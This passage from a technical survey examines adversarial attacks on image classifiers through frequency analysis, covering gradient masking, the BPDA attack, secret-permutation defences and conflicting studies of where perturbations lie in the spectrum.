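Although the two domains allow the same classifiers, training may find a different one in each, depending on the network and the training method. For a fully connected network trained by plain gradient descent, an orthonormal transform makes no difference, and *A case where a spindly two-layer linear network whips any neural network* (2020) gives a short proof. Suppose the first layer computes $Wx$, and we replace every image $x$ by $Ux$, with $U$ orthonormal, and the starting weights $W$ by $WU^\top$. Because $WU^\top Ux = Wx$, the outputs of the first layer and all later layers are unchanged. The gradient for the first-layer weights changes from $\delta x^\top$ to $\delta x^\top U^\top$, where $\delta$ is the gradient at that layer's output, so the two sets of weights differ only by the factor $U^\top$ after every update. If the starting weights are independent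 Gaussian random numbers with equal variance, $WU^\top$ has the same distribution as $W$. Training on cosine coefficients is then as likely to produce any given classifier, with the same adversarial examples, as training on pixels.

Most practical networks don't meet these conditions. Adam and AdaGrad, two popular training algorithms, adapt the step size for each weight separately. According to *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (2020), they keep the symmetry only for transforms that reorder the inputs or flip their signs. Convolution also breaks the symmetry, because it treats neighbouring inputs as related. Faghri and colleagues prove this effect for linear networks that can separate the training classes perfectly. Gradient descent leads a fully connected network towards the classifier that tolerates the largest $\ell_2$ perturbation, but leads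 a two-layer convolutional network towards the one that tolerates the largest perturbation under a limit on each Fourier coefficient. Both networks can represent the same linear classifiers, so the difference comes only from how the architecture affects training.

Rescaling the coefficients also changes what a network learns. Suppose a designer multiplies coefficient $k$ by $s_k$ before a linear layer gives it the weight $v_k$. The effective weight on the original coefficient is then $w_k = s_k v_k$. A gradient step changes $v_k$ in proportion to $s_k$, and therefore $w_k$ in proportion to $s_k^2$. Normalising a coefficient with a standard deviation of 0.1 means multiplying it by 10, so the network learns to use it 100 times faster, while a coefficient with a standard deviation of 10 becomes 100 times slower to learn. Since high frequencies are weak in natural images, normalisation may push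 a network towards them, which would work against a defence meant to make the network ignore them.

Discarding coefficients is the one change that limits the attacker, because perturbations at the discarded frequencies no longer reach the network. Under a pixel budget of $\varepsilon$, the attacker can still move any remaining block coefficient by at least $6.6\varepsilon$, as before. An attack made for another network may lose much of its force if it relies on the discarded frequencies, but an attack made for this network can avoid them.

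Magnitude-only inputs discard the phases, so a network that reads them can confuse a 6 with a 9. When Jafarnia-Jahromi and colleagues rebuilt a picture from its magnitudes, with every phase set to zero, the result was almost unrecognisable. Robust accuracy covers only small changes to an image, so it doesn't count confusions like the one between 6 and 9. Magnitudes also offer little protection against small changes. If a perturbation adds $P$ to a coefficient $F$, the magnitude changes by at most $|P|$, and by exactly $|P|$ if $P$ has the same phase as $F$. An attacker who knows the image can compute its phases and match them.

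### Gradients that mislead an attacker

Logarithms, phase angles and rounding are nonlinear and can spoil the gradient that PGD follows. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) describes gradient masking as anything that defeats attacks by making the gradient useless, whether or not the designer intended it. For example, the gradient may be close to zero, too noisy or pointing the wrong way. The adversarial examples still exist, and an attacker who searches differently can find them.

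The logarithm distorts the gradient because its slope depends on the size of the coefficient. For an input of $\log(1+|F|)$, the slope is $1/(1+|F|)$, which is 1 for a coefficient of zero and less than 0.00001 for the coefficient that holds the mean of a typical 32-by-32 image. The weakest coefficients can therefore dominate the pixel gradient. But moving every pixel by one grey level can change an unscaled coefficient by 650 or more. If that coefficient starts at zero, extrapolating from the slope gives a change of 650 in the input, while the actual change is about 6.5. Without the added 1, the slope has no upper limit. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* reports a similar fault in a defence that randomly switches off parts of the network, where division by numbers close to zero made the gradients explode.

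Phase angles have the same problem at weak coefficients. They also jump from π to −π, and the gradient just below π does not reflect this jump, so PGD may miss a perturbation that would fool the network.

Rounding removes the gradient. If JPEG rounds a coefficient to the nearest multiple of 10, then 37 and 38 both become 40. The slope is zero until the coefficient reaches 45, where the output jumps to 50. *Obfuscated Gradients* introduced a simple way around this, called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real classifier forwards, but replaces the rounding with a smooth stand-in when computing the gradient. For JPEG, the stand-in can be the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, but accurate enough for an attack that takes many steps.

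The same paper used BPDA on thermometer encoding, which, like a spectrum, is a change of input representation. The encoding turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 on a ten-level scale becomes 1111110000. Its designers reported 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of about 8/255, and 80% in combination with adversarial training. BPDA reduced these figures to 0% and 30%. Adversarial training alone keeps about 50%, so adding the encoding made the network less robust, probably because it had trained only against a weak attack. Thermometer encoding was one of nine defences in the study, all from a single 2018 conference. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly.

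### Secret permutations

A hidden permutation leaves the gradient intact but denies the attacker the information needed to compute it. The phase-only defence of Jafarnia-Jahromi and colleagues keeps secret the order in which it shuffles the pixels. An image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels and so more than $10^{1500}$ possible orders, far too many to guess. An attacker who knew the order, however, could apply the chain rule as usual, since a permutation is an orthonormal transform. The researchers tested a transfer attack by training 51 networks with different orders, giving the attacker one of them and trying the resulting images on the other 50. They say that they found no effective way to test an attacker who has the target's weights but not its order, so their claim of security in that case is untested.

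A defense can legitimately rely on a secret, as cryptography does with its keys. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* accepts a secret if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker who queries the system can't extract it. The hidden order is hard to replace, because a new order requires a new network. Results on the second condition are mixed for related schemes that scramble small blocks of pixels. In *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020), attackers who estimated the key succeeded 78% of the time against a scheme that flips bits, but under 4% of the time against one that shuffles pixels. Attackers may not need the key, since *Ensemble of Models Trained by Key-based Transformed Images for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) acknowledges that attacks that estimate gradients without it are still possible against block-wise shuffling.

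### Recognising a masked gradient

Masking shows up in the test results. An attack with many steps should succeed more often than an attack with one, and a larger budget should cause more images to be misclassified. With a budget of 0.5, the attacker can turn every picture into the same uniform grey, so no classifier with ten equally common classes should exceed 10% accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues were suspicious of one defence because its designers reported nearly 40% accuracy at that budget as a sign of strength. White-box attacks should also beat transfer attacks, because the white-box attacker knows everything the transfer attacker does. Thermometer encoding failed this check in its designers' own results, where accuracy was 80% under their white-box attack but 67% on images transferred from another network.

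These traces still turn up in recent work. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), networks that read voting ballots were so confident that their gradients rounded to zero, and on one network the attack's success didn't rise steadily with the budget. A more detailed case comes from Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. The defence gives a network several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions, which amounts to a rough division by frequency. It then combines predictions from several layers with an unusual voting rule called CrossMax. Zhang and colleagues made the attack stronger in stages, on 100 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255:

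| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% |
| PGD on a copy that averages the votes, transferred to the real defence | 32.6% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over the random noise | 27.5% |
| The same, with more steps, more averaging and another loss | 11.3% |

The biggest drop came from attacking a copy without the CrossMax voting rule, so the rule had mainly obstructed the attacker's gradient. Zhang and colleagues also tested the original attack. They retrained the network's last layer so that every image was guaranteed to have an adversarial example nearby, and the attack found one only 60% of the time. An earlier version of the report overstated the defence's weakness because a bug in its attack let perturbations grow to ten times the permitted size. Zhang and colleagues now save the attacked images and check them with a separate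 program.

For a network with frequency inputs, the recommendations of *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* amount to roughly this:

- Attack the whole classifier from pixels to label, including the transform, the logarithm and any rounding.
- Replace steps that have no useful gradient with smooth stand-ins, and average the gradient over any randomness.
- Plot accuracy against the budget until it falls to the level of guessing.
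- Double the number of steps and confirm that the attack gets no stronger.
- Add an attack without gradients and a transfer attack from a similar undefended network, and investigate if either beats the white-box attack.

An evaluation must state the attack's budget in terms of pixel values, even if the attack works on frequency coefficients, and must keep the attacked image within the valid pixel range.

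A defence can survive adaptive attacks. *Keep It Real* (2025) examined defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classification. Adaptive attacks defeated one that had looked strong because of gradient masking. Another, which produces more realistic reconstructions, lost only a little accuracy. Attacks that used its true gradients were usually the strongest or close to it, as expected without masking. However, *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, finds that researchers still lack a unified procedure for diagnosing gradient masking across deterministic and randomised systems.

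## The argument that adversarial signal is high-frequency

Frequency inputs can make a network more robust only if attackers depend on some part of the spectrum that the network could do without. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, make the case that they do. They use a low-pass filter of radius $r$ to split an image $x$ into a low-frequency image $x_l$ and a high-frequency remainder $x_h$, so that $x = x_l + x_h$. The argument then has four steps:

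1. People see only $x_l$, while a network receives both parts.
2. In any finite collection of photographs, $x_h$ is correlated with the labels that people have assigned.
3. Training rewards whatever lowers the loss, so the network may learn to use $x_h$ as well as $x_l$.
4. An attacker can then alter $x_h$ and change the network's answer without anyone noticing.

In a later commentary of the same title, Wang (2020) adds that the argument holds even if networks have no preference for fine detail, as long as training gives them no reason to ignore it.

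### Accuracy against robustness

Wang and colleagues also derive a formal trade-off (Corollary 1) by further assuming that, for some image $x$, the network labels $x$ and $x_l$ differently. If the network labels $x$ correctly, it must mislabel $x_l$, because people give both the same label. If the budget $\varepsilon$ is also larger than the distance $d(x, x_l)$, then $x_l$ is an adversarial example. The network then can't be both accurate and robust on this image, whichever distance measure is used.

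This is correct but weak. It concerns a single image, and the proof would also work for any other change that people ignore but the network doesn't. The condition on the budget is also hard to meet, because the distance between $x$ and $x_l$ is the size of $x_h$, which includes much of every sharp edge in the image.

Take a picture of 32 by 32 pixels whose left half is dark and whose right half is lighter. With $r=12$, the filter changes the pixels beside the edge by an eighth of the difference between the two grey levels. If the halves differ by more than 64 levels, the change exceeds the usual budget of eight. The same calculation for other radii, and for the common Euclidean budget of 0.5, gives the largest difference between the halves that still meets the condition:

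| Radius $r$ | Budget of 8/255 per pixel | Euclidean budget of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 21 levels | 15 levels |
| 8 | 32 levels | 23 levels |
| 12 | 64 levels | 36 levels |

Many photographs contain stronger edges than these, so common budgets are probably too small to meet the condition for most CIFAR-10 images. Yet PGD at 8/255 fools an undefended network on nearly every image. Attackers evidently don't need to remove all the fine detail, and the corollary can't explain most of the adversarial examples they find. The informal argument could still be right, since a small, well-chosen change to $x_h$ might be enough to fool the network.

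### What people use to recognise objects

The premise that people see only low frequencies is too simple. In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) tested which frequencies people need. They asked 14 people to sort grey, low-contrast ImageNet photographs of 224 by 224 pixels into 16 categories. Most of the photographs had noise added in a one-octave band, whose highest frequency is twice its lowest. If weak noise in a band lowers accuracy to 50%, people must depend heavily on that band.

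To recognise objects, people depended on a frequency band about one octave wide, typically centred between 28 and 56 cycles per image. Noise far outside this band did little harm. The bands of 76 neural networks were 2.3 to 6.0 octaves wide and extended beyond the human band at both ends. By this measure, attackers could also exploit low frequencies that people don't need. However, the experiment tested recognition, and people may well notice a low-frequency change that doesn't stop them from recognising the object.

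A CIFAR-10 image is 32 pixels wide, so it can carry at most 16 cycles. Even its finest detail is below the band that people relied on most in this experiment. So $x_h$ is probably hard to see in these images because it is faint, not because its frequency is too high for the eye. Wang remarks that $x_h$ on its own looks mostly black. If an attacker added strong fine detail to such an image, the change would be visible.

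Subramanian and colleagues suggest that networks with narrower bands might be more robust, but among their adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones had wider bands. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) identifies a likely flaw in the test. Adversarially trained networks do badly on low-contrast images even without noise, so almost any noise takes them below 50% accuracy. When Gavrikov and Keuper corrected for this in 48 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in their training, the adversarially trained ones clustered among those with the narrowest bands.

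### What networks learn from fine detail

To find out how useful each part of the spectrum is, Wang and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, on only $x_l$ or only $x_h$ from CIFAR-10. They then tested it on the original, unfiltered test images:

| Radius $r$ | Trained on low frequencies | Trained on high frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 61.7% | 20.0% |
| 8 | 71.5% | 9.2% |
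| 12 | 75.2% | 10.0% |
| 16 | 77.1% | 12.8% |

Low frequencies were much more useful. With $r=4$ the filter keeps only about 50 of the 1,024 coefficients per colour, but the network still classified 62% of the images correctly. The networks trained on high frequencies did little better than the 10% expected from guessing, although they fitted at least 94% of their training images.

These results understate how much information fine detail contains, because the test images had strong low frequencies that were absent from the $x_h$ images used in training. Yin and colleagues avoided this problem by filtering the images in both training and testing. On ImageNet, their networks reached about 50% accuracy from detail so faint that it had to be amplified to be visible in print, and over 30% from images blurred into blobs of colour. Guessing among the 1,000 categories would give 0.1%.

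The choice of test images matters for low frequencies too. On CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues trained and tested a network on low-pass filtered images. The filter kept 225 coefficients per colour, and accuracy fell only from 96.3% to 92.4%. Wang and colleagues' filter with $r=8$ keeps nearly as many coefficients, but their network reached only 71.5% when tested on unfiltered images. Yin and colleagues used a larger network, which explains part of the difference.

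A network can thus learn a lot from fine detail when it gets nothing else. Ordinary training develops this ability much less. Gavrikov and Keuper tested their 48 networks on images with only high frequencies, and even the best network recognised only 9% of them, averaged over several cut-offs.

Weak cues can still change a network's prediction. Wang and colleagues report about 600 images for which a network trained on CIFAR-10 gave $x_h$ the right label and $x_l$ a wrong one. When they repeated the experiment with singular value decomposition, which also separates the main structure of an image from the residue, they found far fewer such images. This suggests that frequency describes what the network picks up better than "noise" in general does.

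Networks also seem to learn fine detail late in training. After a single pass through the training images, Wang and colleagues' network recognised about 40% of them in versions blurred by filtering at $r=4$. When they shuffled the labels, so that the network could only memorise, it learned almost nothing from these blurred versions. They explain that using the low frequencies reduces the loss fastest at first, because those frequencies are most closely tied to the labels.

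Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network during training, made the network use more fine detail. Wang and colleagues think it amplifies high-frequency signals that would otherwise be too faint to learn from.

If reliance on fine detail caused vulnerability, networks that rely on it less should be more robust, but Gavrikov and Keuper found only partial support for this. The networks that best resisted PGD made almost no use of high frequencies, and all of them had been adversarially trained. But robustness varied widely among the networks that relied least on high frequencies, so avoiding fine detail is not enough to make a network robust. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) also separates frequency reliance from robustness, in networks trained with guidance from brain data.

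### Smoothing a network's filters

Wang and colleagues tried to test the causal claim directly, by making a trained network less sensitive to fine detail. They had noticed that adversarially trained networks have smoother filters in their first layer, with smaller differences between neighbouring weights. A smooth filter responds weakly to high frequencies. They therefore smoothed the first-layer filters of finished networks by adding to each weight $w_{i,j}$ a multiple of its eight neighbours:

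$$w_{i,j} \leftarrow w_{i,j} + \rho\sum_{(h,k)\in\mathcal N(i,j)} w_{h,k}$$

The method fills in missing neighbours at the filter's border by repeating the outermost weights. Consider a 3-by-3 filter whose weights alternate between +1 and −1 like a chessboard, with +1 in the corners. It responds most strongly to the finest pattern an image can contain. With $\rho=1$, all nine weights become +1, and the filter sums the pixels under it, which blurs the image.

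These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10 with $\rho=1$. A budget of 0.03 is about 8/255:

| Network | No attack | PGD, 0.03 | PGD, 0.06 | PGD, 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.6% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Ordinary, smoothed | 63.1% | 8.6% | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| Adversarially trained | 70.7% | 40.3% | 13.8% | 3.8% |
| Adversarially trained, smoothed | 63.8% | 33.7% | 17.5% | 13.1% |

At 0.03, smoothing lowered the ordinary network's clean accuracy by 22.5 points and raised its accuracy under attack by 8.3 points. Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack by 40 points and lowered clean accuracy by only 15. Wang and colleagues point out that the smoothed ordinary network beats the adversarially trained one at 0.09, but its accuracy there is 7.8%, and a network that gave every image the same label would score 10% under any attack.

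The smoothed network's accuracy also hardly changes when the budget triples. Perhaps it assigns the same few labels to almost every image, or perhaps PGD got stuck. Either way, these results don't show much robustness.

Wang later described the gains from smoothing as marginal. Neither removing high frequencies from trained filters nor penalising rough filters during training worked better. Although robust networks tend to have smooth filters, smoothing a network's filters doesn't make it robust. Wang concludes that high frequencies are one of several sources of vulnerability. Filtering the input images stopped most attacks, but Wang attributes this to gradient masking.

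Wang and colleagues smoothed the filters after training, when the later layers were already fitted to the unsmoothed filters' outputs. This mismatch may explain much of the lost accuracy, so the result counts less against the original argument. A fairer test would use a network trained from the start to ignore fine detail. Yin and colleagues think such a network should be feasible, because natural images have most of their energy in low frequencies, and removing low frequencies reduces accuracy much faster than removing high ones.

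### An inequality that holds at every frequency

A separate argument tries to show mathematically that attackers should prefer high frequencies. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN*, measure a perturbation $\delta$ by its $\ell_1$ norm, the sum of the absolute changes to all $d$ pixel values. They prove that this norm is at least as large as the change in the coefficient at frequency zero:

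$$\|\delta\|_1 \ge |\hat\delta_0|$$

They infer that changing low frequencies forces an attacker to make larger changes to the pixels, while changing high frequencies doesn't. The inequality is correct, but the inference fails because the same inequality holds for every other coefficient:

$$|\hat\delta_k| = \left|\sum_{n=0}^{d-1}\delta_n\,e^{-2\pi i kn/d}\right| \le \sum_{n=0}^{d-1}|\delta_n|\left|e^{-2\pi i kn/d}\right| = \|\delta\|_1$$

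This follows from the triangle inequality, because each exponential has absolute value 1. The published proof singles out frequency zero only because it sums the pixel changes without first multiplying them by the exponential for another frequency.

For example, the uniform and alternating four-pixel perturbations from earlier both have an $\ell_1$ norm of 4, and each changes its own coefficient by 4. An attacker therefore needs the same $\ell_1$ norm to make that change at the lowest frequency as at the highest. By Parseval's identity, the Euclidean norm doesn't favor high frequencies either. Any reason to prefer them must come from what people notice or what the network has learned.

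The same researchers' measurements of networks are more informative. They removed one frequency at a time from an image and recorded how much the network's score for the class in question fell. On CIFAR-10, the lowest frequency was the most important for every network they tested. The middle and high frequencies contributed almost nothing in adversarially trained networks, while the ordinary network used them more. This supports the claim that ordinary networks use fine detail, but it does not show that using fine detail is what makes them vulnerable.

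### Architecture as a rival cause

Wang and colleagues attribute networks' use of fine detail to the data, where that detail is correlated with the labels. In *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples* (2020), Caro, Ju and colleagues attribute it partly to the network's design. According to their implicit Fourier regularisation hypothesis, convolution with small filters biases training towards high-frequency features, and adversarial perturbations then reflect those features.

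The derivation starts with linear networks. Without nonlinear steps between its layers, a network with $L$ layers reduces to a single list of weights $\beta$, one per pixel, and its output is $\beta^\top x$. As the results of Faghri and colleagues showed, the architecture affects which of the many possible solutions gradient descent tends towards. Earlier work by Gunasekar and colleagues identifies this solution for networks of any depth:

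- In a fully connected network, it is the one with the smallest Euclidean norm $\|\beta\|_2$, whatever the depth.
- In a convolutional network whose filters are as large as the image, it is the one with the smallest $\|\hat\beta\|_{2/L}$, where $\hat\beta$ is the Fourier transform of $\beta$.

With two layers, the second quantity is the sum of the magnitudes of the coefficients. Minimising it favours solutions that use few frequencies, and this tendency is stronger in deeper networks. But the theory doesn't determine whether those frequencies are high or low.

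Caro and colleagues attribute the preference for high frequencies to the small size of the filters used in practice. By the uncertainty principle of Fourier analysis, a filter confined to a few pixels can't also be confined to a few frequencies. In a row of 32 pixels, a filter with 32 equal weights has all its energy at frequency zero. One with three equal weights has only 3/32 of its energy there, and one with a single weight spreads its energy evenly over all 32 frequencies. The spectrum of $\beta$ is the product of the spectra of the filters in successive layers, so high-frequency energy in each layer's filter can also appear in $\beta$.

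The theorem that Caro and colleagues build on this is less conclusive than it sounds. The uncertainty principle also prevents a small filter from being purely high-frequency, so it predicts a spread of frequencies rather than a preference for high ones. A filter with three equal weights, for example, has over 90% of its energy in the lower half of the spectrum. The extension to several layers shows only that an upper limit on the low-frequency energy of $\beta$ falls as layers are added, and the actual energy could already be well below that limit.

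The experiments are stronger evidence. Caro and colleagues hid a faint signal in every CIFAR-10 image, in both the training and the test set. The signal was different for each class and confined to a narrow ring of low, medium or high frequencies. A network that could pick it up would classify every image correctly. One of the comparison networks was "locally connected": it had small filters, but with separate weights at each position instead of shared ones. The following accuracies are for linear networks described as having three layers. Those without a signal come mostly from the published version of the study, *Translational symmetry in convolutions with localized kernels causes an implicit bias* (2024):

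| Network | No signal | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution, small filters | 42.5% | 100% | 94.2% | 98.5% |
| Convolution, image-sized filters | 40.1% | 100% | 39.8% | 41.0% |
| Locally connected | 42.2% | 100% | 47.4% | 54.7% |
| Fully connected | 41% | 100% | 46.4% | 41.2% |

Every network learned to use the low-frequency signal, but only convolutional networks, with both small filters and shared weights, made good use of the other two. Depth also mattered, since the one-layer version reached only 53.6% with the high-frequency signal. All these networks were linear and poor at the original task, so the size of the effect may differ in practical classifiers.

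The link to adversarial perturbations also appeared in nonlinear networks. Caro and colleagues varied the filter size from 3 by 3 to 32 by 32, the full width of the image. With larger filters, the learned weights had a smaller share of their energy at high frequencies. Across five datasets, they compared the frequency below which half of a perturbation's energy lies. This frequency was higher for convolution with small filters on the two CIFAR collections and on photographs of house numbers. The pattern didn't hold for handwritten digits or small pictures of clothing, which contain little useful fine detail.

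Data and architecture therefore seem to act together. Small filters make fine detail easier to learn, but the images must contain fine detail that helps with the task. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) likewise finds that adversarial examples are neither a high-frequency nor a low-frequency phenomenon. The spectra of learned weights and perturbations also match only loosely. In theory they should be the same in a linear network, but Caro and colleagues measured rank correlations of only 0.24 to 0.35.

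Vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and mostly do without convolution, provide another test. Caro and colleagues trained several on CIFAR-10 and compared them with a ResNet-18 whose training they stopped at a similar accuracy, about 80%. The perturbations that fooled the transformers had more energy at low frequencies than those that fooled the ResNet. A transformer's first step still resembles convolution because it applies the same weights to every patch. When Caro and colleagues gave each patch its own weights, the perturbations shifted to still lower frequencies. Chen and colleagues also found that low and middle frequencies matter more in attacks on transformers than in attacks on convolutional networks.

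None of these changes made a network hard to fool. Caro and colleagues ran PGD with 1,000 steps and a perturbation budget of 8/255 against 18 networks, including fully connected networks, transformers, and convolutional networks with small and large filters. The attack succeeded on at least 99.7% of images for every network.

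## Where measured perturbations lie in the spectrum

PGD fooled every kind of undefended network in the previous section, but the perturbations could still differ in frequency between networks. Researchers have measured these frequencies many times since 2019. Their results seem to conflict, with some reporting mostly high frequencies and others mostly low ones. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what they measured and which networks they used.

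### Averaging the spectra of perturbations

The most direct way to measure where perturbations lie in the spectrum is to subtract the clean image from the attacked one, take the DFT of the difference, and average the magnitudes over many images. Yin and colleagues did this for every test image on which PGD succeeded. The average describes what one attack did to one network. It doesn't show that the attack would have failed without those frequencies, or that another attack would use them. They therefore say that studying these statistics is "not a well defined problem", and that this has led to many false claims about detecting attacks.

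The norm used to limit a perturbation affects its spectrum. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, PGD steps along the sign of the gradient, which turns smooth waves into square ones. For example, if the gradient along a row of 32 pixels is a single cycle of a sine wave, its signs are positive for 16 pixels and negative for 16. The resulting square wave has 81% of its energy at one cycle, 9% at three cycles and the rest at higher odd numbers of cycles. A step under a Euclidean budget would leave all the energy at one cycle.

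The space in which an attack searches also affects the frequencies of its perturbations. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) alters the compressed code that an image generator uses for the picture, and a decoder turns the code back into pixels. The resulting perturbations lie close to frequency zero, while those of comparable attacks that alter pixels directly have more energy at middle and high frequencies.

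The choice of plot affects where a perturbation's energy appears to lie. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* reduces a spectrum to a curve by averaging the coefficients at each distance from the centre and dividing by the total. Random pixel noise gives a flat curve under this method, but in a 32-by-32 image, well over half of the noise's energy is between 8 and 16 cycles because most of the coefficients are there.

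### Testing one wave at a time

Yin and colleagues also introduced the Fourier heat map, which needs no attack. For each frequency $(i,j)$, let $U_{i,j}$ be a single real-valued wave with a Euclidean norm of 1. Its spectrum is zero except at $(i,j)$ and the mirror-image frequency. The tester adds this wave to every validation image $X$:

$$\tilde X_{i,j} = X + r\,v\,U_{i,j}$$

Here $v$ sets the strength of the wave and $r$ is $+1$ or $-1$ at random, separately for each colour channel. The network's error rate on these images gives the colour of one point on the map.

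An ordinary Wide ResNet-28-10, a large convolutional network, made many errors on CIFAR-10 images perturbed at all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training and training on images with random noise both greatly reduced errors at high frequencies but slightly increased them at the very lowest. Adding certain strong waves to ImageNet images reduced accuracy to below 10% but left the images recognisable. An attacker could use these waves without knowing the network's gradients.

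A good heat map does not imply adversarial robustness, because it tests 514 waves one at a time on a 32-by-32 channel, whereas PGD adjusts all of them together to suit the image. The strengths of these waves are also hard to compare with the usual adversarial limits. A wave with norm 1 changes the pixels of such a channel by up to 11 grey levels in either direction, which is already more than 8/255 allows.

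The heat map can be misleading even for ordinary image corruptions. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same average spectrum as artificial fog. This improved the network's heat map at low frequencies, but its accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. The fog evidently has structure that its average spectrum doesn't capture.

### Confining an attack to a band

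A third method is to let the attacker use only some frequencies. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying the Harmonic Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Robustness*, do this by filtering the gradient. The study first appeared as *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, which gives the $\ell_\infty$ step as

$$\delta_f = \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(D^{-1}\left(M\odot D(\nabla_x L)\right)\right)$$

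where $D$ is the DCT and the mask $M$ is 1 at the permitted frequencies and 0 elsewhere. The 64 frequencies of an 8-by-8 block, ordered from coarse to fine, count as low from 0 to 32 and high from 33 to 63. Because the sign comes last, some energy leaks into forbidden frequencies, as with the square wave. The Euclidean version doesn't leak.

If an attack confined to one frequency band succeeds, the network has adversarial examples whose perturbations lie mainly in that band. If it fails, a stronger attack in the same band might still succeed. Neither result shows which frequencies an unrestricted attacker would choose.

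### Results that seem to conflict

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus*, report that clean and attacked images differ mainly in their low frequencies. This looks like the opposite of what Yin and colleagues found, while Maiya and colleagues say that the answer depends on the dataset. The networks behind these statements differ:

| Study | Images and network | Attack | Frequencies |
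|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ordinary Wide ResNet-28-10 | PGD | Higher than in natural images |
| Yin and colleagues | CIFAR-10, adversarially trained Wide ResNet-28-10 | PGD | Similar to natural images |
| Huang and colleagues | CIFAR-10, adversarially trained ResNet-20 | PGD, 20 steps, 8/255 | Mainly low |
| *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* | CIFAR-10, ordinary ResNet-18 | PGD, 8/255 | Towards high |
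| *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* | CIFAR-10, adversarially trained ResNet-18 | PGD, 8/255 | Towards low |
| *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* | ImageNet and TinyImageNet, ResNet-18, ordinary or adversarially trained | PGD, 4/255 | Low to middle |

The three studies agree on CIFAR-10 if we separate the networks by training method. Huang and colleagues present their finding of mostly low frequencies as general, but they measured it on an adversarially trained network. Yin and colleagues found the same for that kind of network.

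Huang and colleagues report two further results consistent with this pattern. During adversarial training, the ratio of the constant part of the first layer's output to the rest rose from 1.00 to 6.36, compared with a rise from 1.01 to 2.03 in ordinary training. They also kept only the central 16 by 16 coefficients of each attacked image, a quarter of the spectrum. This raised the adversarially trained network's accuracy under PGD only from 43.1% to 46.1%, so most of the perturbation's effect must have come from that quarter.

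The C&W attack balances success against the size of the perturbation. By contrast with the other results, accuracy under this attack rose from 39.8% to 61.1% when Huang and colleagues removed only the outermost frequencies and kept the central 28 by 28. An attack that keeps its perturbations small tends to stop as soon as the label changes, so almost any later change to the image may undo it. The gain therefore doesn't necessarily mean that C&W depends on high frequencies.

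### Energy or proportion

The same perturbation can also count as mainly low-frequency or mainly high-frequency, depending on whether it is measured by its energy or by its size relative to the image. Suppose an image has a magnitude of 1,000 at a low frequency and 10 at a high one, and an attack adds 20 at the low frequency and 5 at the high one. The perturbation has 16 times as much energy at the low frequency, but it changes the image's magnitude there by only 2%, compared with 50% at the high frequency.

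This explains another apparent conflict. Huang and colleagues plotted the spectrum of the difference between clean and attacked images. Chen and colleagues instead plotted the difference between the logarithms of the two spectra:

$$\log|F_{\text{attacked}}| - \log|F_{\text{clean}}| = \log\frac{|F_{\text{attacked}}|}{|F_{\text{clean}}|}$$

In the example, this is 0.02 at the low frequency and 0.41 at the high one. Chen and colleagues accordingly found the largest differences at high frequencies on CIFAR-10, even for an adversarially trained network. The perturbations for that network had less high-frequency and more low- and middle-frequency content than those for an ordinary network, in line with the other studies.

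Because the logarithmic plot compares only magnitudes, it also misses pure phase changes, such as the one that moved the four-pixel stripe.

Energy is the relevant measure for an attacker with a Euclidean budget, because the budget limits energy. The proportional measure is more useful for predicting a filter's effect, because it shows where the perturbation is strong relative to the image that the filter would damage.

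### Why CIFAR-10 differs from ImageNet

For their main evidence on datasets, Maiya and colleagues compute the gradient of the network's highest class score with respect to the perturbation, then take the DCT of that gradient. They treat the result as proportional to the perturbation's spectrum. This is only roughly true, especially for an $\ell_\infty$ attack, because its steps use the sign of the gradient, which changes the spectrum.

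They also attacked one frequency at a time, which avoids this problem except for the leakage. On CIFAR-10, attacks worked better at higher frequencies against an ordinary network and at lower frequencies against an adversarially trained one. On ImageNet and TinyImageNet, a smaller collection derived from it, ordinary and adversarially trained networks showed the same pattern as each other, and adversarial training improved accuracy at every frequency. The common claim that adversarial training shifts a network's vulnerability from high to low frequencies may therefore be true mostly of CIFAR-10.

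In another experiment, Maiya and colleagues randomly deleted frequencies from the training images and tested the networks on complete images. Deleting 90% of the lowest band (frequencies 0 to 15) lowered accuracy by about 2 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 10 on TinyImageNet and 35 on ImageNet. Deleting most of the highest band had little effect except on CIFAR-10. This suggests CIFAR-10 networks can get more from fine detail than ImageNet networks can. It doesn't mean CIFAR-10 networks can do without low frequencies, because random deletion left each one in some of the training images.

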